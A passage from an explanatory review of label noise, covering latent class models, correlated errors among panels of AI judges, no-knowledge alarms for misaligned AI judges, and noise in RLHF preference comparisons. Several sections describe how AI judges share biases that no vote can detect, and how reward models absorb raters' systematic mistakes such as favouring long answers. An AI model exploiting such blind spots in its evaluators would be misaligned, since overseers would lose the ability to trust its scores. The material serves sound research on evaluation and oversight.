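| Good answers approved | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bad answers approved | 0.20 | (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.34 |
| Bad answers that three raters all approve | 0.8% | 15% |
| Share of unanimously approved answers that are good | 99% | 83% |

With a hundred raters per answer, nearly every good-looking answer would win a majority, and one in six of those answers would still be bad. The labels would look the same, and the Dawid-Skene model would still return 0.9 and 0.2, if half of the good-looking answers were bad, or if looks had nothing to do with quality and the labels were worthless.

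Conditional independence fails in the right-hand column. Among bad answers, one rater's approval makes another's more likely, with a correlation of 0.35. No test can detect this from the labels, because a test of conditional independence can only check whether some division of the answers into two groups makes the labels independent. Dividing the answers by how they look does this, even though the intended division is between good and bad answers.

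### When independence can be tested

A shared mistake becomes detectable if it creates a third kind of answer. Suppose the raters are only sometimes fooled by bad answers that look good, and approve them with probability 0.5. Half of all answers then have an approval probability of 0.9, a tenth have 0.5 and the rest have 0.2. No division of the answers into two groups makes the raters' labels independent within each group.

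Three labels per answer still would not reveal the problem. As the section on repeated labels showed, three raters with separate error rates give exactly as many free label frequencies as there are unknowns, while four raters leave six spare degrees of freedom. With three raters, the two-class model can therefore fit perfectly and still be wrong. In this example, it would give estimates that 54% of answers are good and that raters approve 89% of the good ones and 22% of the bad ones. The true figures are 50%, 90% and 26%. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for the three-test case and remarks that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

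With a fourth label, the website can test the two-class model it fitted to three. The model predicts that all four raters will approve 33.4% of the answers, and they actually approve 33.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a discrepancy this small, the website would need four labels for each of about 11,000 answers, even if it knew that all raters had the same error rates. More labels per answer would make the problem much easier to see. With 50 raters, the numbers of approvals would cluster around 45, 25 and 10. The website could tell from the middle cluster that there is a third kind of answer, but not whether these are bad answers that look good or good answers that look bad.

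Six degrees of freedom are also too few to estimate every possible dependence. Four raters form six pairs, and each pair may share errors on good answers, on bad answers or on both, which makes twelve possible terms. The analyst has to choose which ones to include. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* describes a common procedure for more than three tests, which is to add correlation terms to the model and see whether the fit improves. It found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between laboratory methods. This result is reassuring only to the extent that such checks detect correlations that exist.

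### How well the tests work

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests. Only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, and only among people with the disease. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, test accuracy and strength of dependence. They then fitted a model that assumes independence and applied three standard checks of that assumption. A residual correlation plot shows, for each pair of tests, the observed correlation minus the one the fitted model implies. The other two checks, G² and χ², compare observed with expected counts.

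| Check | Detected that the model was wrong | Flagged the dependent pair (1 and 2) | Flagged an independent pair (3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correlations | 74% | 12% | 65% |
| G² | 65% | 10% | 50% |
| χ² | 68% | 10% | 50% |

The checks usually detected a problem but tended to point to the wrong pair of tests. In one setting, half the people had the disease, and all four tests were right 90% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Any two independent tests would then agree on 82% of people, but tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87%. The independence model can explain such high agreement only by overestimating the accuracy of tests 1 and 2. It reproduced their agreement almost exactly, at 86%, but put the agreement between tests 3 and 4 at 79% instead of 82%, so the larger discrepancy appeared between two tests that were in fact independent.

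With 5,000 people instead of 500, the residual correlations wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in 80% of datasets, up from 47%. Stronger dependence between tests 1 and 2 made the plot *less* likely to flag them. The checks worked when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the dependent pair, because the model then fit the accurate tests. In one such setting, the residual correlations flagged the dependent pair every time and no other pair.

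These percentages are averages over settings that the researchers chose, so they don't give the odds for any particular dataset. But the pattern held in most settings, and a website that followed the same procedure could easily dismiss its two independent moderators and keep the two who share errors. It would also overestimate how accurate the remaining pair is. In the simulations, the model overestimated the dependent tests' sensitivity (the share of sick people they detect) by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 in some datasets. Its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time, and about 5% of the time in simulations with 5,000 people.

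An alternative is to decide in advance which tests may share errors. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for dependence even when its existence is uncertain, because the more general model gives only slightly less precise estimates. Their motivating case is melioidosis, a bacterial infection tested for with four blood tests and a culture. The blood tests work in similar ways, and severe cases may be easier for all of them to detect, so dependence among them is plausible. The model treats the culture as independent of the blood tests. This advice is sensible when a test like the culture is available, but there is no obvious equivalent for moderators who all read the same text.

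The form of the dependence matters too. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, examined models that describe it differently. For example, cases may vary gradually in difficulty, or some may be so clear that every test gets them right. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, the estimated error rates depend on which form one assumes, but it is nearly impossible to tell from the data which is correct. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that identifying the correct form is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests. Few websites have more than ten moderators label each comment. In a follow-up paper, Albert and Dodd found that knowing the true status of even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form.

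Even with newer models, analysts still need to know which tests share errors. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that adds an interaction term for each dependent pair of tests within each true class, using simulations based on real studies of HIV, tuberculosis and other diseases. When the dependent pairs were specified in advance, the model did substantially better than one that assumed independence, though its performance varied. When they were not, the model included every pair, with priors that shrink weak interactions towards zero. This worked reasonably well if the dependence existed only among the sick, but with more complicated patterns the fitting procedure often failed to converge.

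### Panels of AI judges

Shared errors are easier to study in AI judges (language models that grade or label text) because the same judges can label thousands of items that have reference labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main dataset, MNLI, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each item was the most common answer among 100 people.

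Kohli summarizes the panel with a formula for the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On MNLI φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. However many judges one adds with the same average correlation, the formula never exceeds 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

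All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if they erred independently. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, and no one could tell from the votes which ones were wrong. The judges shared a tendency to label items as contradictions. That label accounted for 51% of the mistakes on the items they all got wrong, but only 16.5% of the reference labels. Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

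The table gives the accuracy of the combined labels. SNLI has the same task as MNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two explanations fits a story, and in RewardBench it is to choose which of two AI answers is better.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
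| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than majority vote on MNLI and slightly better on AlphaNLI. It beat majority vote by several points on the independent simulated votes described in the section on repeated labels. The best single judge matched or beat the whole panel, but identifying that judge requires reference labels.

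Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three datasets with a panel of 32 judges. By Kohli's formula, the panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.7 votes by the same formula on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, Kohli's measure treats a judge who picks the second label and one who picks the third as making the same error. Li and colleagues instead compared the judges' vote shares with the human shares, and asked how many randomly drawn human labels would match the human shares equally well. This gave 2.3 to 3.8 across the original three datasets. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from the human shares are, gave 4.2 to 6.5. A panel's effective size therefore depends on the measure, but by the first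 two measures 32 judges were worth fewer than four people.

Errors would cluster somewhat even without a common bias, because everyone makes more errors on hard items. Suppose judges err independently on every item, at a rate of 5% on the easy half of the items and 45% on the hard half. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.21 across the dataset, so the formula gives nine judges 3.3 effective votes and any number of judges at most 4.7. Yet a large enough panel would label every item correctly by majority vote, because most judges are right on each one. A low number of effective votes therefore doesn't prove that judges share a bias or that adding more judges is pointless.

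Kohli's comparison with people illustrates this. Kohli estimated the figure for human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100 human ones. This makes the simulated people err independently on each item, but ten of them still counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

To account for item difficulty, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and predicted the panel's accuracy from each judge's error rates within each group. On MNLI, this explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. With ten groups, between 66% and 87% of the gap remained, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that the errors the judges share are not due only to items that people find hard. It does not rule out that some items are hard for language models and easy for people, which would look the same as a shared bias.

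The reference labels may also be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three newer language models with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent, although Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to fail in different places. On all seven sets of items with graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that noisy labels could produce this pattern, but so could AI judges that are all stricter, or all more lenient, than the human raters.

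### Modeling the shared bias

If judges share a bias, one can try to model it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats AI judges' scores as the result of hidden quality and one or more hidden confounders, such as a preference for long answers. It first splits the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix into a sparse part, which represents links between individual judges, and a low-rank part, which represents the influence of factors common to many judges.

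It then has to separate quality from the confounders. The first of two versions of this step is for scores that follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Two hidden factors can usually be mixed in many ways that explain the same correlations, so Zhao and colleagues assume that the factors are independent, differ in strength and have orthogonal effects on the judges. The effects are orthogonal if the product of each judge's responses to quality and to the bias, summed over all judges, is zero.

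This assumption is restrictive. If every judge's score rises with quality, the products can cancel only if the bias raises some judges' scores and lowers others'. A shared preference for long answers violates it. In the extreme case where every judge adds the same bonus for length, the scores contain only the sum of quality and bonus, and no analysis of the scores can separate the two. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from orthogonality cause small errors, which helps when most of the bias differs between judges.

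The second version sorts the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once both quality and the confounder are known. It then extends the three-label method to four hidden classes: good and bad answers, each with and without the confounder.

Both versions still need a rule for choosing which factor is quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the one that accounts for most of the judges' common variation. In the looks-good example, that factor is the answers' looks, so the method would label looks as quality. When the default may be wrong, they suggest using a small set of human-rated answers, which would fix the problem if the raters don't also judge by looks. On 12 public benchmarks, the method reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores, so its assumptions can be close enough to the truth to be useful. Kohli doubts that such methods can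 overcome the correlations in the nine-judge panel, because its most similar judges come from different developers.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, deal with a different decision. A label already exists, and the system must choose whether to accept it, ask another reviewer to check it, obtain a fresh label, send the item to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. The chance that a reviewer passes the label is

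P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^−(±w + Δ)),

where w is the reviewer's reliability, with a plus sign if the label is correct and a minus sign if it is wrong, and Δ is the push from any shared bias.

Suppose w is 1. Without bias, reviewers pass a correct label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. If a bias of Δ = 2 favors the wrong label, they pass it 73% of the time too. Yang and colleagues call this aliasing. Further checks of the same kind cannot distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that the bias favors. A system that assumes independent reviewers doesn't account for this, so if it started from even odds, it would assign the wrong label a probability of about 99% after ten typical reviews.

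JABER avoids this by keeping a probability for every combination of "correct or wrong" and "biased or not", and by switching to another source of evidence when more reviews would be uninformative. If people who write a fresh label have a reliability of 1.5 and the bias pushes them by only 0.5, they will agree with a correct label 82% of the time when there is no bias, and with a wrong label that the bias supports 27% of the time. In simulations where bias made repeated checks unreliable, tracking correctness and bias together reduced the combined penalty for errors and reviews by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking them separately. Planning several steps ahead reduced it by 10.05% compared with planning one step ahead.

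JABER requires the user to supply most of what is unknown in the looks-good example: the possible biases, the label each one favors, and how strongly each affects reviewers, fresh labelers and arbitrators. It also assumes that a bias is either present or absent throughout an item's review, and that judgements are independent once the biases are known. If the list omits a bias, JABER can be as overconfident as the system it replaces. If a listed bias makes a wrong label look correct in every source of evidence, JABER will stay uncertain, because no evidence it can collect will distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that the bias favors.

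### What disagreement proves

When two raters disagree about an item with one correct label, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate, however their errors arise. In the looks-good example, two raters disagree on 23.6% of the answers, so their error rates must average at least 11.8%. Their actual error rate is 14% if looks match quality, and 22% if a sixth of the good-looking answers are bad.

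*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a general method on this idea. The user sets a requirement, for example that every judge be right on at least 70% of the items of each true label. For every possible count of each label in the unknown answer key, the method checks whether the judges' labels are compatible with the requirement. If they never are, the method raises an alarm, because at least one judge must have failed it.

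In the example, two graders judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers from the benchmark MT-Bench, choosing A, B or a tie for each pair. One grader is the AI model GPT-4, and the other is a vote among the people who made the benchmark. One chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, and the other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. Suppose that, for each true label, both graders are right on at least a share t of the pairs. Both must then have chosen A at least t times the number of true As, and since one of them chose A only 4 times, t times the number of true As is at most 4. The same reasoning gives limits of 10 for B and 3 for ties. The true labels add up to 25, so adding the three limits gives 25t ≤ 17. At least one grader is therefore right on no more than 68% of the pairs for at least one true label.

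Corrada-Emmanuel puts the threshold lower, at about 46%, and Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, states that a requirement of 50% would already set off the alarm. This appears to be a mistake, because the published counts are compatible with the following answer key:

| One grader | Other grader | Comparisons | Possible true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A |
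| A | B | 2 | A |
| Tie | A | 1 | A |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| Tie | B | 6 | B for five, tie for one |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |

With this key, the first grader is right on 5 of 6 As, 10 of 15 Bs and all 4 ties. The second is right on 4 of 6 As, all 15 Bs and 3 of 4 ties. Both are right on at least two thirds of every label, so the alarm should go off only if the requirement is stricter than that. By the human experts' votes, one grader was right on only 25% of the As and the other on only 14% of the ties, and logic alone can prove only a small part of that failure.

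A correctly computed alarm has no false positives if every item has one correct answer, however strongly the judges' errors are correlated. It can't identify which judge failed, and it doesn't go off when all the judges agree, because they could all be right about every item or all be wrong about every item. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that a doubtful answer key can be entered as one more judge. If the alarm goes off only after the key is added, either the key or one of the judges falls short, but the counts don't show which.

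## Noise in human preference comparisons

People who give feedback on a chatbot usually compare two of its answers instead of labeling each one as good or bad. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training language models to behave as people want, turns these preference comparisons into a training signal:

1. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one.
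2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score (its reward) so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.
3. The language model learns to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier self.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, merges the last two steps by training the language model directly on the comparisons. With or without DPO, mistakes in the first step carry through to the model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 10% more flipped comparisons can lower performance by 30%.

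### The Bradley-Terry model

Both methods normally use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The reward model is trained to assign the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable.

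The formula has no term for how careful the raters are. Multiplying the difference in reward by a sharpness β adds one, with β high for careful raters and low for careless ones. If 73% of choices favor A, the difference may be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1. Multiplying all rewards by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish careful raters who see nearly equal answers from careless raters who see very different ones.

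This rarely matters for training, because developers can adjust the penalty in the third step to suit the scale of the rewards. But it means that comparisons can show only how noisy one group of raters is relative to another, not how noisy either is in absolute terms. If one group prefers A 88% of the time and another 73%, the first group is half as noisy, provided that both want the same things from an answer.

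Raters may also make slips that have nothing to do with the rewards, such as clicking the wrong button. If this happens at a constant rate ε, and p is the Bradley-Terry probability, the observed probability is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). This is the formula for uniform noise from the first section, with p as the clean posterior. The table compares raters who slip 10% of the time with raters who never slip but see smaller differences between the answers:

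| Difference in reward | No slips | 10% slips | No slips, differences a quarter smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 95.3% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 98.9% |

For differences up to 2, the last two columns are almost the same. The small gap between them is weak evidence of slips, because real raters need not follow the Bradley-Terry curve exactly. Slips become visible only for pairs with an obvious answer, where agreement with that answer levels off at 1 − ε, here 90%. These pairs serve as anchor points, so someone has to confirm that their answers are obvious.

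*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study in which people rated how similar two AI responses were, with some identical pairs included as checks. The identical pairs got the maximum score in 46 of 48 ratings, which suggests a slip rate of about 4%, at least on items that take no effort to judge.

### Swapping the order

A rater who favors whichever answer comes first will sometimes pick a different answer when the order is reversed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four AI judges 1,200 pairs each, in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge.

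If each pair is shown in both orders, a judge who tossed a coin would choose the same position both times in 50% of pairs. The rate of such choices alone therefore doesn't separate position bias from indecision, but their direction does. A coin-tosser would choose the first position twice about as often as the second position twice, while a biased judge would choose one position more often. If ties are allowed, one also has to count the pairs that a judge calls a tie in only one order.

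People seem to show less position bias than LLM judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined human comparisons in which the order of the responses was random, and people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Individual raters could still have opposite biases that cancel out in the average, which only a swap test on each rater would reveal.

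Randomizing the order of the answers turns position bias into uniform noise, which preserves the ranking of the answers. Suppose 20% of all choices go to the first answer regardless of content. Each answer comes first half the time, so the choices look as if they had a constant slip rate of 10%. If the dataset doesn't record the order, nobody can later tell this noise from other slips.

### Asking the same person twice

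Suppose 70% of the raters who compare two answers choose A. This could happen in two very different ways:

| | Everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 | 70% of people always choose A, 30% always B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for A | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement between two people | 58% | 58% |
| Agreement of one person with themselves | 58% | 100% |

The 58% is 0.7² + 0.3², the chance that two independent choices are both A or both B. The two columns look the same in a dataset where each person judges a pair once, but they call for different responses. More labels would average out the noise in the first column, while the second may contain no noise, and no single reward fits everyone in it.

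Real groups will usually fall in between. If each person has their own probability of choosing A, repeat agreement exceeds agreement between people by twice the variance of those probabilities. In this example, a repeat agreement of 79% would mean that half the variation in choices comes from lasting differences between people and half from chance. The calculation assumes that people neither remember their first choice nor change their minds.

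Published figures for agreement between people are much easier to find than figures for repeat agreement. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. If every pair of arguments split people in the same proportion, that split would be about 67 to 33, but the 56.0% figure fits either column of the table. Ties make such figures even harder to compare. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44.0% of the time, but they chose opposite sides in only 10% of cases. In the remaining cases, one saw a tie and the other didn't.

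*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured repeat agreement directly. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. In each pair, one answer drew on personal facts about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. In 75 comparisons where they had first preferred one answer, they preferred the same one again 68.0% of the time.

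If everyone had a settled preference and answered against it at a constant rate, independently each time, that rate would be 20%, since two answers would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The true rate of reversals may be lower, because participants who switched to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent.

Agreement was 73.9% when the first judgement had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". Bradley-Terry would predict this, and because of the difference the paper tested its models only on the stronger preferences. But the percentages come from just 46 and 29 comparisons by ten people, so a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

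People may be more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters saw some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. On a five-point scale, they gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. The average change was at most a third of a point.

### Looking for cycles

If every answer has a single reward and raters make no errors, nobody can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Noise can also produce such a cycle, so finding one doesn't refute the single scale. A rater who chooses at random produces a cycle in 25% of triples, and a Bradley-Terry rater does so in about 13% of triples whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

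Under the Bradley-Terry model, if raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time. The model also implies that when many people judge the same triple, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A should be as common as its reverse. A clear excess in one direction would count against the model, or against the assumption that a rater's three judgements are independent.

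Pooled data can contain cycles even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes the same point about repeated choices by one language model, which may switch between several consistent rankings. The test therefore needs all three judgements from one rater, preferably in random order, since *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that AI models with a strong position bias were more likely to produce cycles.

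### What consistency can establish

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should apply such tests before deciding how to combine people's judgements. Besides repeats and changes of order, it recommends asking the same question in different words. It draws on survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked about the same political issue months apart. Those people seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness.

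In two datasets of people's ratings of AI output, PRISM and PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because inconsistent annotators may also hold different views from the rest.

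Models such as Bradley-Terry, which treat choices as random draws around a reward, don't show why a rater is inconsistent. A rater who finds two answers equally good and one who has no view would both choose at random. A perfectly consistent rater may still be answering the wrong question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and would give the same answer each time a comparison was repeated. A rater who is reliably fooled by a confident tone would also be consistent.

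### Separating what people want from how they err

Could a more complete record of someone's behavior solve this problem? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it could not. They describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R specifies how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p turns that reward function into behavior, and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in every situation, and looks for a pair that satisfies

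p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so collecting more data would not help.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. This is true because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward function is. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward function. An AI system that maximizes one of them could do very badly by the person's real values. Whatever the system does, there is a reward function for which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

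Scientists often escape such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Here are four explanations of a rater who always picks the longer of two answers:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Picks the longer answer regardless |
| The longer answer | Picks what they want |
| The shorter answer | Picks the opposite of what they want |
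| The more accurate answer | Mistakes length for accuracy |

Choosing the simplest explanation would not favor the last one, even though most people would find it the most sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Every explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. The first three explanations add only a few lines to that description, so all three are close to the minimum length.

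The second explanation is a version of the error-free explanation from the earlier sections, in which every observed label is correct. The third is its mirror image. Every explanation has a mirror image that produces the same behavior, in which the person wants the opposite of R and the planner pursues the opposite of what it is given. The mirror image is about as simple as the original. In the Bradley-Terry model, changing the sign of both the rewards and β leaves every probability the same. Comparisons alone therefore don't even show that raters tend to choose the answer they consider better.

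Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the first three. They argue that a sensible explanation has to quantify every bias. For example, it would have to specify how much more irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple method for inferring values from behavior despite centuries of trying. Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would not distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite.

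One objection to measuring simplicity by program length is that the length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their results to "reasonable" languages, where operations such as reversing a sign are short. This limit seems fair, because a language designed to favor the right explanation already contains the answer.

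A second possible solution is to narrow down the planner by treating apparent biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is extremely difficult and assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution. Asking people what they want is another option, but speech is also behavior, so this only helps if one assumes that people mostly know what they want and report it honestly.

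Armstrong and Mindermann propose making such assumptions openly. People often agree when they infer each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that, given a few of them, the rest can be inferred from data. They mention an early attempt that takes a planner with only random errors and adapts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

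RLHF with a Bradley-Terry model relies on the crude normative assumption that whatever raters systematically choose is what they want, and that only random departures from those choices are errors. If raters favor long answers because they mistake length for accuracy, the reward model learns to score long answers higher.

### Does preference noise depend on the pair?

Several recent papers state that the noise in preference data is instance-dependent. This is true by definition if the true label is the answer with the higher reward and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. A rater then picks the wrong answer nearly half the time when the rewards are almost equal, 27% of the time when they differ by 1, and 12% when they differ by 2. The more interesting question is whether raters make errors beyond these that also vary from pair to pair.

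Xu and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends on the pair being compared. In their model, a person first chooses according to Bradley-Terry, and then distraction or tampering may flip the choice. The flip probability is a logistic function of three features of the pair: the length of the answers, how improbable they are under the language model, and the gap between the model's current ratings of them.

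As with other instance-dependent noise, separating the two stages requires assumptions beyond the data. Xu and colleagues rely on the tendency of networks to learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels. They train the language model briefly, use it to fit the flip model, and then alternate between training the two models. Their proof that the flip model converges assumes that the true preference probabilities are known.

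Xu and colleagues mostly tested the method on label flips they created themselves. They generated a random logistic model of the same general kind and flipped the label of every pair to which it gave a flip probability of at least 0.8. With 40% of the labels flipped, a small language model trained with their method picked the right answer in 70.8% of test pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, compared with 54.1% for the next best method. Without added flips, the lead was smaller, with 73.1% against 70.8%. Only this smaller gain bears on naturally occurring noise, and UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, not from people.

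The flip model's features include the average length of the two answers and how much their lengths differ, but not which answer is longer. The model can therefore represent raters who get careless when answers are long, but not raters who prefer the longer answer, so that preference would end up in the reward.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) also start by assuming forms of noise in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots from comparisons of two stretches of movement. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, and the researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of them. In different versions, they flipped comparisons between movements that looked alike, movements that differed greatly in the force applied, or movements that the reward model rated almost equally.

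These patterns often did more damage than uniform noise to RIME, a method designed to filter out random flips. In one task with 40% flips, the robot's average score was 309 under uniform noise but nearly zero when the flips fell on pairs that were both similar and close in predicted reward. The patterns could also do less damage than uniform noise. In another task at the same rate, flips on similar movements alone left a score of 360, against 120 under uniform noise.

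Li and colleagues found such a pattern in real judgements made by AI models that can process images. They asked the models to compare snapshots from two tasks and checked the answers against the known reward. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the smallest model got 45.8% of comparisons wrong, but its errors were mostly on images that looked alike. A system trained on these judgements did far better than one trained on judgements with uniform noise at the same rate. In a harder task with a robot arm and a soccer ball, the model's judgements were almost random and training failed. The study included no human raters and leaves open how often people make such errors.

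Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published noise rates for existing datasets. They ran Cleanlab, software based on confident learning, and counted the share of samples it flagged:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
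| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The last two rows more likely reflect how Pan and colleagues prepared the data than the severe corruption they infer. Their reward models score each answer without the competing answer as input. For the first three datasets, they describe using ratings of single answers, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. HH-RLHF consists of comparisons instead. Its training set has 160,800 of them, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so Pan and colleagues appear to have split each comparison into one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer.

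Splitting each comparison into two separately labelled answers creates apparent errors even when every judgement is right. Suppose answer quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and annotators compare random pairs and always choose the better answer. An answer with a quality of 0.9 will still be paired with a better one a tenth of the time, and will then be labelled "rejected". A classifier that judges quality perfectly gives this answer a 90% chance of being "chosen", so confident learning counts the label as an error. Over the whole dataset, confident learning would estimate that one label in six is wrong. If the classifier's predictions are unrelated to quality, the estimate rises to one half.

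The 47.8% for SHP is close to what a useless classifier would give. The dataset has no annotators in the usual sense. Its successor, SHP-2, derives preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, according to *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026). A comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. These labels can be wrong about quality, since people also upvote jokes and popular opinions, but Cleanlab's figure doesn't measure how often.

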